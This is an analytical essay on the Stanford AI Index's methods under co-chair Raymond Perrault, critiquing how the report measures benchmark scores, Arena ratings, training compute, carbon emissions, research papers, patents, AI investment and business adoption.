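# How the Stanford AI Index Measures AI Capabilities, Investment and Policy under Raymond Perrault

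## How the AI Index is produced and what Raymond Perrault does

The AI Index is a yearly report from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) that gathers figures on AI research, the performance of AI models, investment, laws and public opinion. The name also refers to the small team that writes the report and the steering committee that guides them. The ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), came out in April 2026 and runs to more than 400 pages. It has nine chapters, on research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion, followed by a methodology appendix. The project's home page, Stanford HAI's *AI Index*, describes the work as tracking, collating, distilling and visualizing data. Gathering new data is a smaller part of the work.

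Raymond Perrault, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International in California, has been on the AI Index's steering committee since the beginning. He now co-chairs it with Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California.

### Origins in the One Hundred Year Study

The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, which the AI researcher Eric Horvitz and his wife Mary Horvitz endowed at Stanford. AI100 started in December 2014 with a plan to convene a panel of experts about every five years for at least a century (Grosz and Stone, 2018, *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*). The first panel reported in September 2016. Five years is a long gap in this field, and AI100 soon added the Index as an annual complement.

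Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, had the idea for the AI Index and recruited its committee, according to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* (2017). Besides Perrault, the early members included the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, then at MIT, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI. The first edition appeared in November 2017 and tracked at least 18 measures, including academic papers, course enrollment, startups, job openings and media mentions. Shoham said that people discussing AI were "flying blind" for lack of data. He conceded that the report was very US-centric and that its investment figures covered venture capital but not government or corporate money.

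The university's announcement compared the new index to gross domestic product and the S&P 500. The comparison is a little generous, since each of those is a single number calculated under fixed accounting rules, while the AI Index is a collection of separate series. The committee has been wary of combining these series into one number. In 2019 it built an online tool for comparing countries and let users choose the settings, because, as *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) put it, single rankings of countries are "notoriously tricky". That edition tracked three times as many datasets as the one before.

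### Perrault's part

Perrault researches natural language processing and speech act theory, which treats utterances as actions such as asking or promising. He directed SRI's Artificial Intelligence Center from 1988 to 2017, according to SRI (2026). His official biography, Stanford HAI's *Ray Perrault*, also names him as a principal investigator of CALO, a project funded by the US defense research agency DARPA to build an office assistant that learns from its user. Siri came out of that project. He has been president of the Association for Computational Linguistics and co-editor-in-chief of the *Artificial Intelligence Journal*.

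According to SRI, Perrault has co-chaired the committee since 2017, but the Index's own mastheads show a more gradual rise. In 2019 Shoham was chair and Perrault was "report coordinator". By the fourth edition, AI Index (2021), Perrault and Clark were co-directors and Shoham had become founding director. In 2026 Perrault and Gil signed the introduction as co-chairs, although Ballon (2026) calls Gil the chair in *AI in 2026* and HAI's home page still lists her as chair-elect. The most likely explanation is that these sources date from different stages of a handover from Perrault to Gil.

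Perrault's work on a given edition is harder to identify. The 2026 acknowledgments list him under the introduction and all nine chapters. Only four other people appear in every list: Gil, editor-in-chief Sha Sajadieh, research manager Loredana Fattorini and Vanessa Parli of Stanford. But the lists don't distinguish between contributions of data, analysis, advice and commentary. The appendix attributes its methods to the Index team or outside partners, so it would be a mistake to credit Perrault personally with a method such as the way the Index classifies papers. He has helped direct the project and has been unusually open about why the work is hard.

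His fullest public remarks on that come from Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), a September interview he gave with Clark and Saurabh Mishra, then a researcher at the Index. Perrault said that people who want more government funding have reason to choose numbers that show underinvestment, while others may choose numbers that show heavy spending and great impact. He also said it is hard to decide what counts as AI, because the field has borrowed from logic, linguistics, psychology and statistics, and many advances now come from people in the fields that apply it, such as bioinformatics and finance.

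Perrault used self-driving cars as an example. AI is important to them but makes up a fairly small share of the cost of building one, so counting the whole investment as AI spending overstates it. The Index itself faced this problem. Its 2019 edition, which Perrault had coordinated, listed autonomous vehicles as the largest category of global AI investment, at $7.7 billion or 9.9% of the total.

He was just as doubtful about measuring economic effects. People can ask a phone many more questions in a day than they could once have looked up, but it is unclear whether that makes them more productive. He noted that Google describes itself as an AI company, but nobody really knows how much of its revenue comes from AI. For technical performance, he wanted to measure accuracy as well as how much data and computation a system needs and how well it copes with real-world data that differ from its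 training data.

The interview followed a workshop that the Index had held in October 2019 for more than 150 experts. Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), in *Measurement in AI Policy*, boiled some 40 presentations down to six open problems:

- how to define AI
- what counts as technical progress
- how to use data on publications
- how to measure economic impact
- how to measure effects on society
- how to measure the risks of deployed systems

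Most of the detail comes from the speakers, so the paper doesn't reliably show which arguments Perrault himself would emphasize. But two of the problems it raises recur in every later edition of the Index.

One difficulty is how to define AI. Mishra and colleagues point out that the choice of definition affects estimates of research productivity, investment and labor demand. Participants could not agree on whether an AI company is one that makes AI tools, one that uses them, or both. The 2026 edition uses a separate definition for each dataset. GitHub, the code-hosting site, counts a public software project as AI if its topic labels or keywords match, or if its code depends on a library such as PyTorch. For research papers, the Index team uses a catalogue of 2,369 AI topics within computer science. This is probably the only workable approach, but it means that "AI" covers different things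 in different charts, so readers should be cautious about comparing growth rates between them.

The other is the instability of benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI models. Work on a single dataset can lead to overfitting, where a system becomes good at the quirks of the test and progress looks larger than it is. Researchers also drop easy tests for harder ones, which cuts long time series short. Gil and Perrault returned to this problem in their 2026 introduction, writing that benchmarks are saturating, meaning that the best models now score too close to the top for the tests to separate them. They added that the leading labs disclose less. In 2020 Perrault had seen the opposite trend, with researchers increasingly reporting in papers on new models how much computing they had used.

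### How an edition comes together

The steering committee, 18 people in 2026 including the co-chairs, guides the project. Sajadieh and Fattorini lead the staff, with three affiliated researchers and two students. They write the report and use ChatGPT and Claude to refine and copy-edit the drafts. Outside organizations supply much of the data. Stanford HAI thanks seven of them in 2026, including Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI models; Lightcast, a job-market firm; LinkedIn; and Quid and McKinsey, which provide figures on investment and business use.

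A chart in the finished report may therefore have any of three origins, and they call for different kinds of caution.

The Index's staff collect some figures themselves, such as attendance at AI conferences. For 2025, they used the totals that organizers had posted online and wrote to the other organizers. The method is easy to follow, but the totals depend on what each organizer counts as an attendee. When the pandemic moved conferences online in 2020, the Index recorded that attendance at nine of them almost doubled. Some of that increase must be because logging in is easier than traveling.

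For other figures, an outside partner both collects the data and does the calculations. Zeki, a company that tracks technical talent, gives the Index counts of AI specialists based on 658,000 people outside China who have contributed to research, data repositories or new models. It reconstructs their careers from public information and purchased data, uses their work histories to assign each person to a country for each year, and records a change of country as a move. If a profile has no recent activity, Zeki treats the last known residence as current.

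That last step matters because one of the edition's headline claims is that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, with an 80% fall in the last year alone. The claim appears to rest on Zeki's records. Someone who moved recently and hasn't updated their profile still counts as living in the old country, which would lower the newest figures. Zeki knows about the lag and smooths its trends with a 12-month moving average, but smoothing can't add moves that haven't been recorded yet. The long decline may well be real, but the size of the final year's drop is much less certain.

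The remaining figures come from a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, and cover downloads from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The platform's public numbers are all-time totals, which don't show trends. Longpre's team worked with Hugging Face staff to get usage over time, with repeat requests by the same user on the same day filtered out, and filled in missing values by hand and by estimation. The series runs only from March 2022 to August 2025 and includes just the 200 most-downloaded models each week, which account for 49.6% of all downloads. It can show what happens among popular models but provides little information about less popular ones.

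Many figures mix these origins. The count of AI papers, for example, comes from the Index's own classification of records in a public database. Neighboring charts in the same style can come from quite different sources, which readers can check in the appendix.

### Funding and independence

Five of the 18 committee members in the 2026 edition are affiliated with companies. Clark is at Anthropic and James Manyika is at Google, both of which build leading AI models. Juan Carlos Niebles divides his time between Stanford and Salesforce, Shoham between Stanford and the model developer AI21 Labs, and Terah Lyons works at the bank JPMorgan Chase. Judging by the acknowledgments, their involvement seems to vary. Clark and Lyons are not listed as contributors to any chapter, while Niebles and Shoham are listed for the technical performance chapter, which compares companies' models.

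Companies have also paid for the Index from the start. Google, Microsoft and the Chinese news platform Toutiao funded the first edition alongside AI100. In 2020 Mishra and colleagues named McKinsey, Google, OpenAI, Genpact, AI21 Labs and PwC as sponsors. HAI now shows the logos of its "supporting partners" without amounts. A third-party summary, Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), lists them as Google, OpenAI, Quid, Infosys, the US National Science Foundation and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The only publicly recorded sum among these is a $78,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, made under its program on risks from advanced AI and listed in its *Stanford University — AI Index* (2021).

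An obvious objection is that firms whose products the report measures help to pay for it, and some of their people help to steer it. A firm can also have several roles at once. Around 2020 McKinsey was both a sponsor and a data supplier, and Manyika, who then worked at its research arm, sat on the committee. Google now has a seat on the committee and, if the third-party list is right, helps fund the report, while its models appear in the rankings.

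The Index has responded mostly by asserting its independence and publishing its data. Shoham told VentureBeat in *AI Index 2019 assesses global AI research investment and impact* (2019) that the aim was to be "religious about the quality and objectivity of the data". The Index has called itself an independent initiative since at least 2019, and each edition from that year on that described its public data included the numbers behind the charts and an account of sources. In the 2026 introduction, the Index argues that neutral measurement matters because so much data on AI comes from organizations with a stake in its success. That is true, and several of the Index's own data suppliers have such a stake.

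Publishing the data addresses one concern, that someone might distort a number when charting it, and also helps readers catch mistakes. For example, the 2026 report puts generative AI adoption in the United Arab Emirates at 64%, but *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), HAI's own article on the release, puts it at 54%. Readers can check the underlying file to see which figure matches the data.

The appendix is less useful for figures that partners compute, because readers can criticize the methods it describes but cannot repeat them. GitHub assigns software projects to countries using their owners' IP addresses, which outsiders don't have. Hugging Face releases the detailed usage data behind the download series only on request.

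It is harder to rule out bias in which measures get a chapter, which partners supply them and which findings go at the front, because the raw data contain only what somebody chose to include. A rule on when committee members must step aside would help, but the front matter of the 2026 edition, which discloses everyone's employer, sets out none. However, the same edition reports that AI incidents rose from 233 to 362 in a year and that average scores on an index of AI companies' transparency fell from 58 to 40, and its co-chairs write that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report. A committee controlled by its sponsors would probably have left those findings out, so crude interference looks unlikely. The findings are little evidence against subtler bias, such as the omission of a measure that nobody on the committee thought to propose.

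## How the Index measures capabilities and training resources

### Where benchmark scores come from

Stanford HAI takes the Index's benchmark scores from public leaderboards and repositories, and from companies' own papers, blog posts and product announcements, rather than running the benchmarks itself. The team writes in the appendix that it assumes the scores companies report are accurate. This assumption is awkward because the co-chairs remark that independent tests do not always confirm developers' results, and some of those developers have staff on the steering committee. According to the technical performance chapter, labs also prompt their models in different ways, which makes the scores hard to compare.

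This assumption matters little for the many charts that use outside testers, such as the company Vals AI for tax and law questions and Epoch AI for science questions.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub, shows the size of the problem most clearly. The model gets a codebase and a description of an issue, and has to write a working fix. The report's timeline of model releases credits Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with at least 77.2% on this test, which is probably Anthropic's own figure. A chart later in the same chapter puts the model at 71.4%. The chart includes only runs that used the same agent, the software that lets a model read files and run commands, so companies can't raise their scores by building a better one. Both numbers may well be right, but the difference of about 6 points is as large as the spread among the chart's top ten models.

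### Scores relative to people

To show different benchmarks on one chart, the Index divides the best model's score each year by a human baseline, the score that people reached on the same test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best model scored 93% in 2025 and expert validators scored 81.2%, so the relative score is about 115%. On OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, the best model scored 66.3% and people scored 72.35%, so the relative score is about 92%.

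The human baselines come from very different groups. GPQA's comes from experts, OSWorld's from computer science students, and that of MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, from the best human expert. On LongBench v2, which asks questions about long documents, human experts scored 53.7% under a 15-minute limit. The top model's 57.7% would count as 107% of that baseline, but the experts might well have beaten it with more time. The highest possible score relative to the baseline also varies by test. A perfect score would be 123% of the baseline on GPQA Diamond, but only 100% on a test that people answer perfectly.

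The edition uses this scale in one of its headline claims, that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to near 100% of the human baseline in a single year. The top score on the chapter's leaderboard chart is 76.8%, but the chapter describes a rise "from approximately 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025", which a reader could easily take to mean that models now solve nearly every task. The section on the benchmark gives no human score, so readers cannot check the percentages. If 76.8% is close to the full baseline, the baseline must be somewhere in the high 70s.

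The 60% starting point is also puzzling. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on how unevenly AI abilities have grown, quotes the previous edition of the Index as reporting a one-year gain of 67.3 percentage points on SWE-bench, which requires a raw score of at least 67.3% in 2024. Dividing that score by a human baseline can't lower it to 60%, because no baseline exceeds 100%. The two editions must be using different scores for 2024, perhaps because they drew on different versions of the test or different agents. The rapid improvement is real, but I would not trust 60% as its starting point.

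### What a gap of 2.7% means

The Index's claim that the performance gap between the United States and China has "effectively closed" relies on Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings similar to Elo ratings in chess. In March 2026 the top US model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The Index divides the difference of 39 points by 1,464 and reports a US lead of 2.7%.

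This percentage means very little, because the zero point of an Elo-type scale is arbitrary and only differences between ratings matter. Arena could add 1,000 points to every model without changing a single prediction, and the same gap would be 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000 instead, the gap would be 8.4%. Even on the existing scale, the percentage depends on the choice of denominator, so the Index gives the lead of closed models over open ones (which anyone can download) as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another.

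A better way to read the gap is to convert it into an expected share of votes. On the standard 400-point scale, a model that leads by *d* points should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

with ties counting as half a win. For 39 points this is about 56%. The same formula can be applied to the other gaps that the Index reports as percentages.

| Comparison on Arena | Gap in points | Gap as the Index reports it | Implied vote share of the leader |
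|---|---|---|---|
| Closed over open models, May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| Closed over open models, August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
| US over Chinese models, February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| US over Chinese models, March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Closed over open models, March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |

Users would therefore prefer the US model about five times in nine, a small lead but clearly larger than in February 2025, when the odds were about even. "Effectively closed" is a defensible description of the gap voters notice in ordinary chats, but it is less accurate for harder work. The size of the gap seems to depend heavily on the task. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, all of the top 15 entries in the Index's chart come from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, although many are variants of the same few models. But on SWE-bench Verified, the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 is only one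 point behind the leader, and on CorpFin, a test on long credit agreements, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 comes first.

### Flaws in the tests

The Arena ratings are also open to some doubt. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few providers could test several private versions of a model before release and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

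This inflates ratings even if nobody cheats. Suppose a company enters 27 equally good versions and chance shifts each rating by about 10 points. The highest-rated version will then score roughly 20 points above its true level, half the current US-China gap.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. In their experiments, training on such data improved results on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, by up to 112% in relative terms, enough to raise a score of 20% to about 42%. If US companies have benefited more from access to this data, the true US lead could be smaller than 39 points. But the estimates are from April 2025, and the leading model in March 2026 came from Anthropic, so it's hard to say how much of the lead this explains.

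Wrong or ambiguous questions are another source of error. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), Truong, Tu and colleagues used statistics to find such questions. Their method borrows an idea from educational testing theory, that students who do well overall should also tend to do well on each question. If strong models keep missing a question that weak ones get right, the answer key may be wrong, and an expert should check it. They applied the method to nine benchmarks, and up to 84% of the questions it flagged were faulty.

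The Index presents the results as "error rates" ranging from 2% for MMLU Math to 42% for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. This looks like a misreading, because the axis of its chart is labeled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that proved to be faulty. On that reading, experts confirmed 21 bad questions in GSM8K, or 1.6% of its 1,319 questions, though there may be more among those nobody checked. The chart doesn't show the 84% figure either, so its bars may come from a different version of the method, but in either case they don't show that 42% of GSM8K is invalid.

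Even modest error rates can matter when the top models' scores are close. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a finding by Gema and colleagues that 6.5% of questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, have errors in their answer keys. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, the top 15 models are only about 4 points apart. Errors lower all models' scores to some extent, so they don't necessarily change the order, but they make small differences hard to interpret.

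Memorization is probably a bigger worry for claims about progress. The same paper cites work by Liang and colleagues that tested whether models could name the file containing a bug from only a description of the problem. Models succeeded far more often on the software projects in SWE-bench than on other projects, which suggests that they had seen the benchmark's code in training. Some newer tests try to avoid this. MathArena, for example, gives models math competition problems soon after the competitions take place.

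*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024. It includes only work mainly about the limitations of benchmarks, so it is useful as a catalogue of what can go wrong, but not for estimating how often problems occur.

To its credit, the Index cites all three studies. It still reports benchmarks as key indicators of progress, which I think is reasonable. A rise from 12% to 66% on OSWorld is too large for a few bad questions to explain, though they could explain a lead of one or two points.

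Any yearly report on these scores also goes out of date quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the best score rose from under 10% to 38.3% between 2024 and 2025. Even in the revised version of the 2026 edition, the text and charts date from different times. For Vibe Code Bench, which asks models to build complete web applications, the text gives OpenAI's GPT 5.2 a score of nearly 47%, while the chart beside it shows 53.5%.

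### Which models count as notable

The Index relies mostly on Epoch AI's database for data on the resources that go into AI models. Epoch includes a model as notable if it advanced the state of the art, has historical significance or is highly cited, among other criteria. Epoch's staff select the models by hand, and the Index warns that the result is not a census.

The counts also change after publication, because Epoch keeps adding new and old models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the earlier version of the 2026 chapter, used a copy of the database from February 12 and counted 50 US, 30 Chinese and 5 South Korean notable models for 2025. The revised report used a copy from April 22 and counted 59, 35 and 8. The ratio of US to Chinese models barely changed, but South Korea's count rose by 60% in ten weeks.

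New entries alone can't explain the increase, because the three countries gained 17 models while the worldwide total rose by only 7, from 95 to 102. A model with authors in several countries counts once for each country, and Epoch may also have added country data that was missing in February.

The revision reverses one of the chapter's findings. Both versions state that companies and universities released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. The charts show 98 models for 2024, so the statement was true of the February total for 2025 but is false of the April one. It seems the team updated the charts but not the sentence. More generally, the latest year will tend to look low because papers need time to collect citations, and historical significance takes even longer to become clear. I would treat any decline in the final year as provisional.

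### Estimating compute and cost

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. When a developer doesn't publish it, Epoch usually estimates it in one of two ways. One is to count the operations:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it is trained on. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

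The other way starts from the hardware:

compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the training run actually achieves.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to apply both formulas. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta also reported 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilization, the second formula gives 4.4 × 10^25, about 16% more. Some of the chip-hours may have gone to work other than the main training run, or utilization may have been a little lower. The Index plots compute on a scale where each step is a factor of ten or more, so this difference would hardly be visible.

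Llama is a favorable case, however. When a developer discloses nothing about a model, someone has to guess the inputs, and any error affects the estimate of compute. Guessing twice the true number of chips, for example, doubles the estimate.

If neither method is feasible, Epoch can infer a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. This is better than having no estimate, but it brings all the problems of benchmarks into the compute data. The resulting estimates also can't be used to study how compute affects performance, because they already assume a relationship between the two.

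These indirect methods are becoming more important as labs disclose less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. Reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but the Index rightly cautions that these figures probably understate growth, because the largest models may be missing. It also acknowledges that it can't fully confirm its finding that US models use more compute than Chinese ones, because US developers don't report their figures.

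Earlier editions used similar inputs to estimate what training runs cost. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) describes the method, which can price a run either at cloud rental rates or as the cost of electricity plus a share of the chips' cost, based on how much of their useful life the run used. For Llama's 30.84 million chip-hours, each extra dollar per chip-hour adds about $31 million to the estimate. The 2026 edition has no section on training costs in its research and development chapter, and its appendix describes no method for estimating them.

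### Carbon emissions from training

The Index does its own calculations for carbon emissions, covering 52 models. It uses an online calculator by Lacoste and colleagues, which in essence multiplies three numbers:

emissions = chip-hours × power per chip × carbon emitted per unit of electricity

Chip-hours come from Epoch or from the developer's technical paper. The team infers the cloud provider from known partnerships, such as OpenAI's with Microsoft, and the region from where the developers work. Inferring the region this way could make an estimate too high or too low, because companies often put data centers far from their offices.

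For newer chips such as the H100, the team substitutes the older A100, which probably makes the estimates too low. An A100 is rated at about 400 watts and an H100 at about 700, so if both run for the same number of hours, the substitution understates electricity use by around 43%. The estimates also leave out chip manufacturing and the power that idle equipment uses.

The substitution seems to affect some models more than others. The Index's figure for Llama 3.1 405B, 8,930 tons of CO₂ equivalent, matches the one Meta published, which assumes 700 watts per chip. For DeepSeek v3, the Index gives 597 tons. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At 400 watts per chip, 597 tons implies 0.54 kg of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, which is plausible for China's coal-heavy grid, while 700 watts would imply only 0.31 kg, which is implausibly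 low.

I therefore suspect that the Index used the A100's power for DeepSeek but not for Llama. If so, DeepSeek's emissions at 700 watts would be about 1,045 tons, and Llama's would still be about 9 times as high, compared with 15 times in the Index's chart.

The largest estimate is for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 72,816 tons. The Index notes that this is more than an average car emits in its lifetime, but it is about 1,150 times as much. The method isn't precise enough to justify five digits. The appendix doesn't list the chip-hours, power or region behind the figure. If the team used the A100's power for a model trained on H100s, the correct number could be as high as 127,000 tons, before any error in the other inputs. A fairer summary would be tens of thousands of tons, and possibly more than 100,000.

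## How the Index counts research, patents, investment and business use

The Index's figures on papers, patents, investment and business use are counts and survey results rather than test scores. Most of their problems come from deciding what to include and which country to credit.

### Research papers

The Index takes its publication data from OpenAlex, an open database of more than 260 million research publications. OpenAlex sorts papers into about 4,500 topics, using a model that considers each paper's title, abstract, journal and citations. Stanford HAI starts with only the English-language papers that OpenAlex places in computer science. This excludes research published in Chinese, and may exclude a paper on detecting tumors with AI if OpenAlex classifies it under medicine.

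The Index runs the titles and abstracts of the remaining papers through the CSO Classifier, which uses the Computer Science Ontology, a map of about 15,000 research topics and the links between them. The classifier searches the text for topic names, then for words with related meanings, and finally removes topics that don't fit and adds broader ones. A paper apparently counts as AI if it ends up with at least one AI topic.

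The team then looks up the paper in DBLP, a curated computer science bibliography, by its digital identifier or, if that fails, by its title and year. The team uses DBLP to determine whether the paper belongs to a journal or a conference because OpenAlex's labels can conflict. Each paper is counted in the year of its most recent version, so a 2022 preprint published in a journal in 2024 counts for 2024.

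The Index counts about 258,000 AI papers for 2024, or 40.9% of all computer science publications in OpenAlex. The next chart divides them by type of venue, but its categories add up to about 264,000, and the Index doesn't explain the extra 6,000.

The breakdown by topic can be more misleading. The Index reports that machine learning was the most common topic, at 37%, but this is its share of all the topic labels in the chart, and one paper can have several labels. The chart shows about 196,000 papers on machine learning, which is 76% of the total.

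The Index assigns papers to countries by full counting, which credits a paper once to every country among its authors' institutions. If 30 of 100 papers have authors only at American institutions, 50 only at Chinese institutions and 20 at both, full counting credits the United States with 50 papers and China with 70. Fractional counting, the alternative, would split each joint paper in half and credit them with 40 and 60.

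| Method | United States | China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 50 | 70 | 120 |
| Fractional counting | 40 | 60 | 100 |

In this example, China leads by 40% under full counting and by 50% under fractional counting, so full counting makes countries that often work together look closer in output. Under full counting, a "share" can also mean either a share of papers or a share of credits. The United States took part in 50% of the papers but has only 42% of the credits. The Index's published shares for 2024 add up to exactly 100%, so they are probably shares of credits. If so, China took part in somewhat more than the reported 17.8% of papers.

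The largest category in that chart, at 39.3%, is "unknown", which covers papers for which OpenAlex has no usable information about the authors' institutions. Without them, China's share would be about 29% and the US share about 12%. The Index reports that the US share fell by 3 percentage points in 2024, but the unknown share jumped in the same year, which lowers every country's share. India's lead over the United States, 7.6% to 7.3%, is just as uncertain.

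The Index cites a paper on missing institution data in OpenAlex and notes that other databases have the same gap. But the Index decides how to present the gap, and it does so inconsistently. Its chart by country includes papers with unknown institutions, while its chart by sector leaves them out.

For its list of the 100 most-cited papers of each year, the team checks affiliations by hand, which should reduce errors. But it assigns organizations to the country of their headquarters, so a paper from an American company's laboratory in Beijing would count as American. Full counting has a large effect here too, since the ten leading countries receive 155 credits for the 100 papers from 2024. The United States has 46 and China 41, with another 15 for Hong Kong, which the Index lists separately. Together, China and Hong Kong have between 41 and 56 papers, depending on how many they share, so the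 US lead may depend on whether Hong Kong is counted as part of China.

### Patents

The Index takes its patent data from the European Patent Office's PATSTAT Global database. It covers patents granted since 2010 and identifies AI patents in two ways. It searches titles and abstracts for AI keywords, after machine translation where necessary, and it checks the subject codes that patent offices assign. The team used AI models to help draw up the keywords and the list of codes, and checked some results by hand. It then merged the two sets, so a patent apparently has to pass only one of the tests. This catches more AI patents but also includes those that either method wrongly identifies as AI.

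Companies often patent the same invention in several countries. To avoid counting it several times, the Index groups the patent documents into a family, which it counts once and credits to the authority that first granted a patent. Suppose a laboratory in Seoul applies in South Korea, the United States and China, and the US office grants a patent first. The Index counts one patent for the United States, even though nobody there worked on the invention.

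By this method, China had 74.2% of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States had 12.1%. Most of the patents first granted in China probably belong to Chinese applicants, since inventors tend to file at home first, but the figures don't show how many. The method also credits fast offices with inventions that slower offices are still examining.

The rule works especially badly for small countries and for Europe. A German company that gets its first grant from the European Patent Office may not count toward Germany's total at all. The Index also divides patents by population, which puts Luxembourg second in the world with 12.25 per 100,000 people. That is only about 80 patents, and the applicants could have come from anywhere. (The text prints these rates as percentages. It also gives the US total as 15,290, where the chart shows 15,920, the number that fits the 12.1% share.)

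Counting grants gives a trivial patent the same weight as an important one, so the Index also measures how often later patents cite earlier ones. The United States accounts for more than half of these citations worldwide. But the Index acknowledges that Higham and colleagues questioned in 2021 whether citations reflect technological impact, and that patents mostly cite others from the same country. These objections, which apply to patent citations in general, are a good reason not to treat the US share of citations as a corrected version of China's share of grants.

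### Investment

The investment figures come from Quid, a data analysis company that searches more than 8 million company profiles. A company counts as an AI company if its description or website contains "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". Quid takes the funding data from the financial database Capital IQ and fills gaps with Crunchbase, which covers startups better.

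This search depends on how companies describe themselves. Once a company qualifies, all its funding seems to count, including money spent on vehicles, factories or sales staff. Perrault described this problem with self-driving cars. AI's popularity makes it worse by giving more companies a reason to put "AI" on their websites.

The private investment series includes only companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. The economy chapter applies this threshold from 2013 and the appendix from 2015, and the Index doesn't reconcile the two dates. The threshold probably matters little to the totals, since the average deal in 2025 was $66.5 million. Both the average and the total for 2025 leave out 324 of the year's 5,505 deals because nobody disclosed their size.

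Private investment came to $344.7 billion in 2025. The Index also reports $581.7 billion of "corporate investment", which covers investment in AI companies generally, not just spending by corporations. This total includes private investment, $214.4 billion of mergers and acquisitions, and about $23 billion of public offerings and minority stakes. An acquisition mainly pays the previous owners and may give the company no new money for research. Private investment is therefore a better guide to new funding, although Quid's definition of a private placement includes debt as well as shares. The chapter's first highlight calls private investment the fastest-growing part, at 127.5%. That can't be right, because acquisitions grew by 132.6% and the total by 129.9%.

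AI companies in the United States attracted $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025, 23 times China's $12.4 billion. A few very large deals contributed heavily to the US total. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March, and Anthropic's $13 billion round in September was larger than China's total for the year.

The Index warns that the comparison understates China, because the Chinese government also invests through guidance funds, state-backed funds that seek both profits and progress on official priorities. It cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That sounds large enough to change the picture, but a few calculations suggest that it doesn't for 2025:

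- Spread evenly over 24 years, $184 billion is $7.7 billion a year. Adding this to China's 2025 figure gives about $20 billion and still leaves the United States 14 times ahead.
- Spending was probably higher in recent years. But even if the funds had invested the entire $184 billion in 2025 alone, China's total would be $196 billion, almost a third below the US total.

The correction matters more over a longer period. Since 2013, private investment has come to $757 billion in the United States and $132 billion in China, a ratio of 5.7. Adding all the guidance money to China's side reduces the ratio to 2.4. This adjustment is rough because some of the money dates from before 2013, the estimate leaves out 2024 and 2025, and Quid may already have counted part of it. According to the chapter, Quid's figures don't account for government-backed funding, but the appendix lists governments among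 the investors whose stakes Quid records.

Another large omission is what big technology companies spend on their own data centers. Quid records events in which a company raises money or changes ownership, so its data leaves out a data center that Google builds with its own revenue. The Index covers this spending in a separate chart and says that Google reported more than $150 billion of it in 2025. That figure looks too high, since Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported about $91 billion for the year. The Index may have used a forecast for 2026.

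Even $91 billion is seven times all the private AI investment in China. Adding such spending to Quid's total would count some dollars twice, because investors give money to OpenAI, OpenAI rents computing power from a cloud provider, and the provider uses the income to build data centers. The sum would also include spending on data centers that are not for AI.

### Business use

The Index reports that 88% of organizations used AI in 2025, up from 78% a year earlier. The figure comes from an online survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, which 1,993 people in 105 countries answered in June and July 2025. An organization counts if the respondent says it uses AI in at least one business function, so a retailer whose marketing team uses a chatbot counts the same as one that has reorganized its whole business around AI.

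McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP. This corrects for differences in response rates between countries, but not for the kinds of companies that respond. About 38% of the respondents work for organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, though such organizations are a tiny fraction of all businesses. The weighting also doesn't help if people interested in AI are more likely to answer. The Index calls the results "directional rather than comprehensive", but its figure for generative AI is inconsistent, at 70% in the chapter's highlights and 79% in the text and chart.

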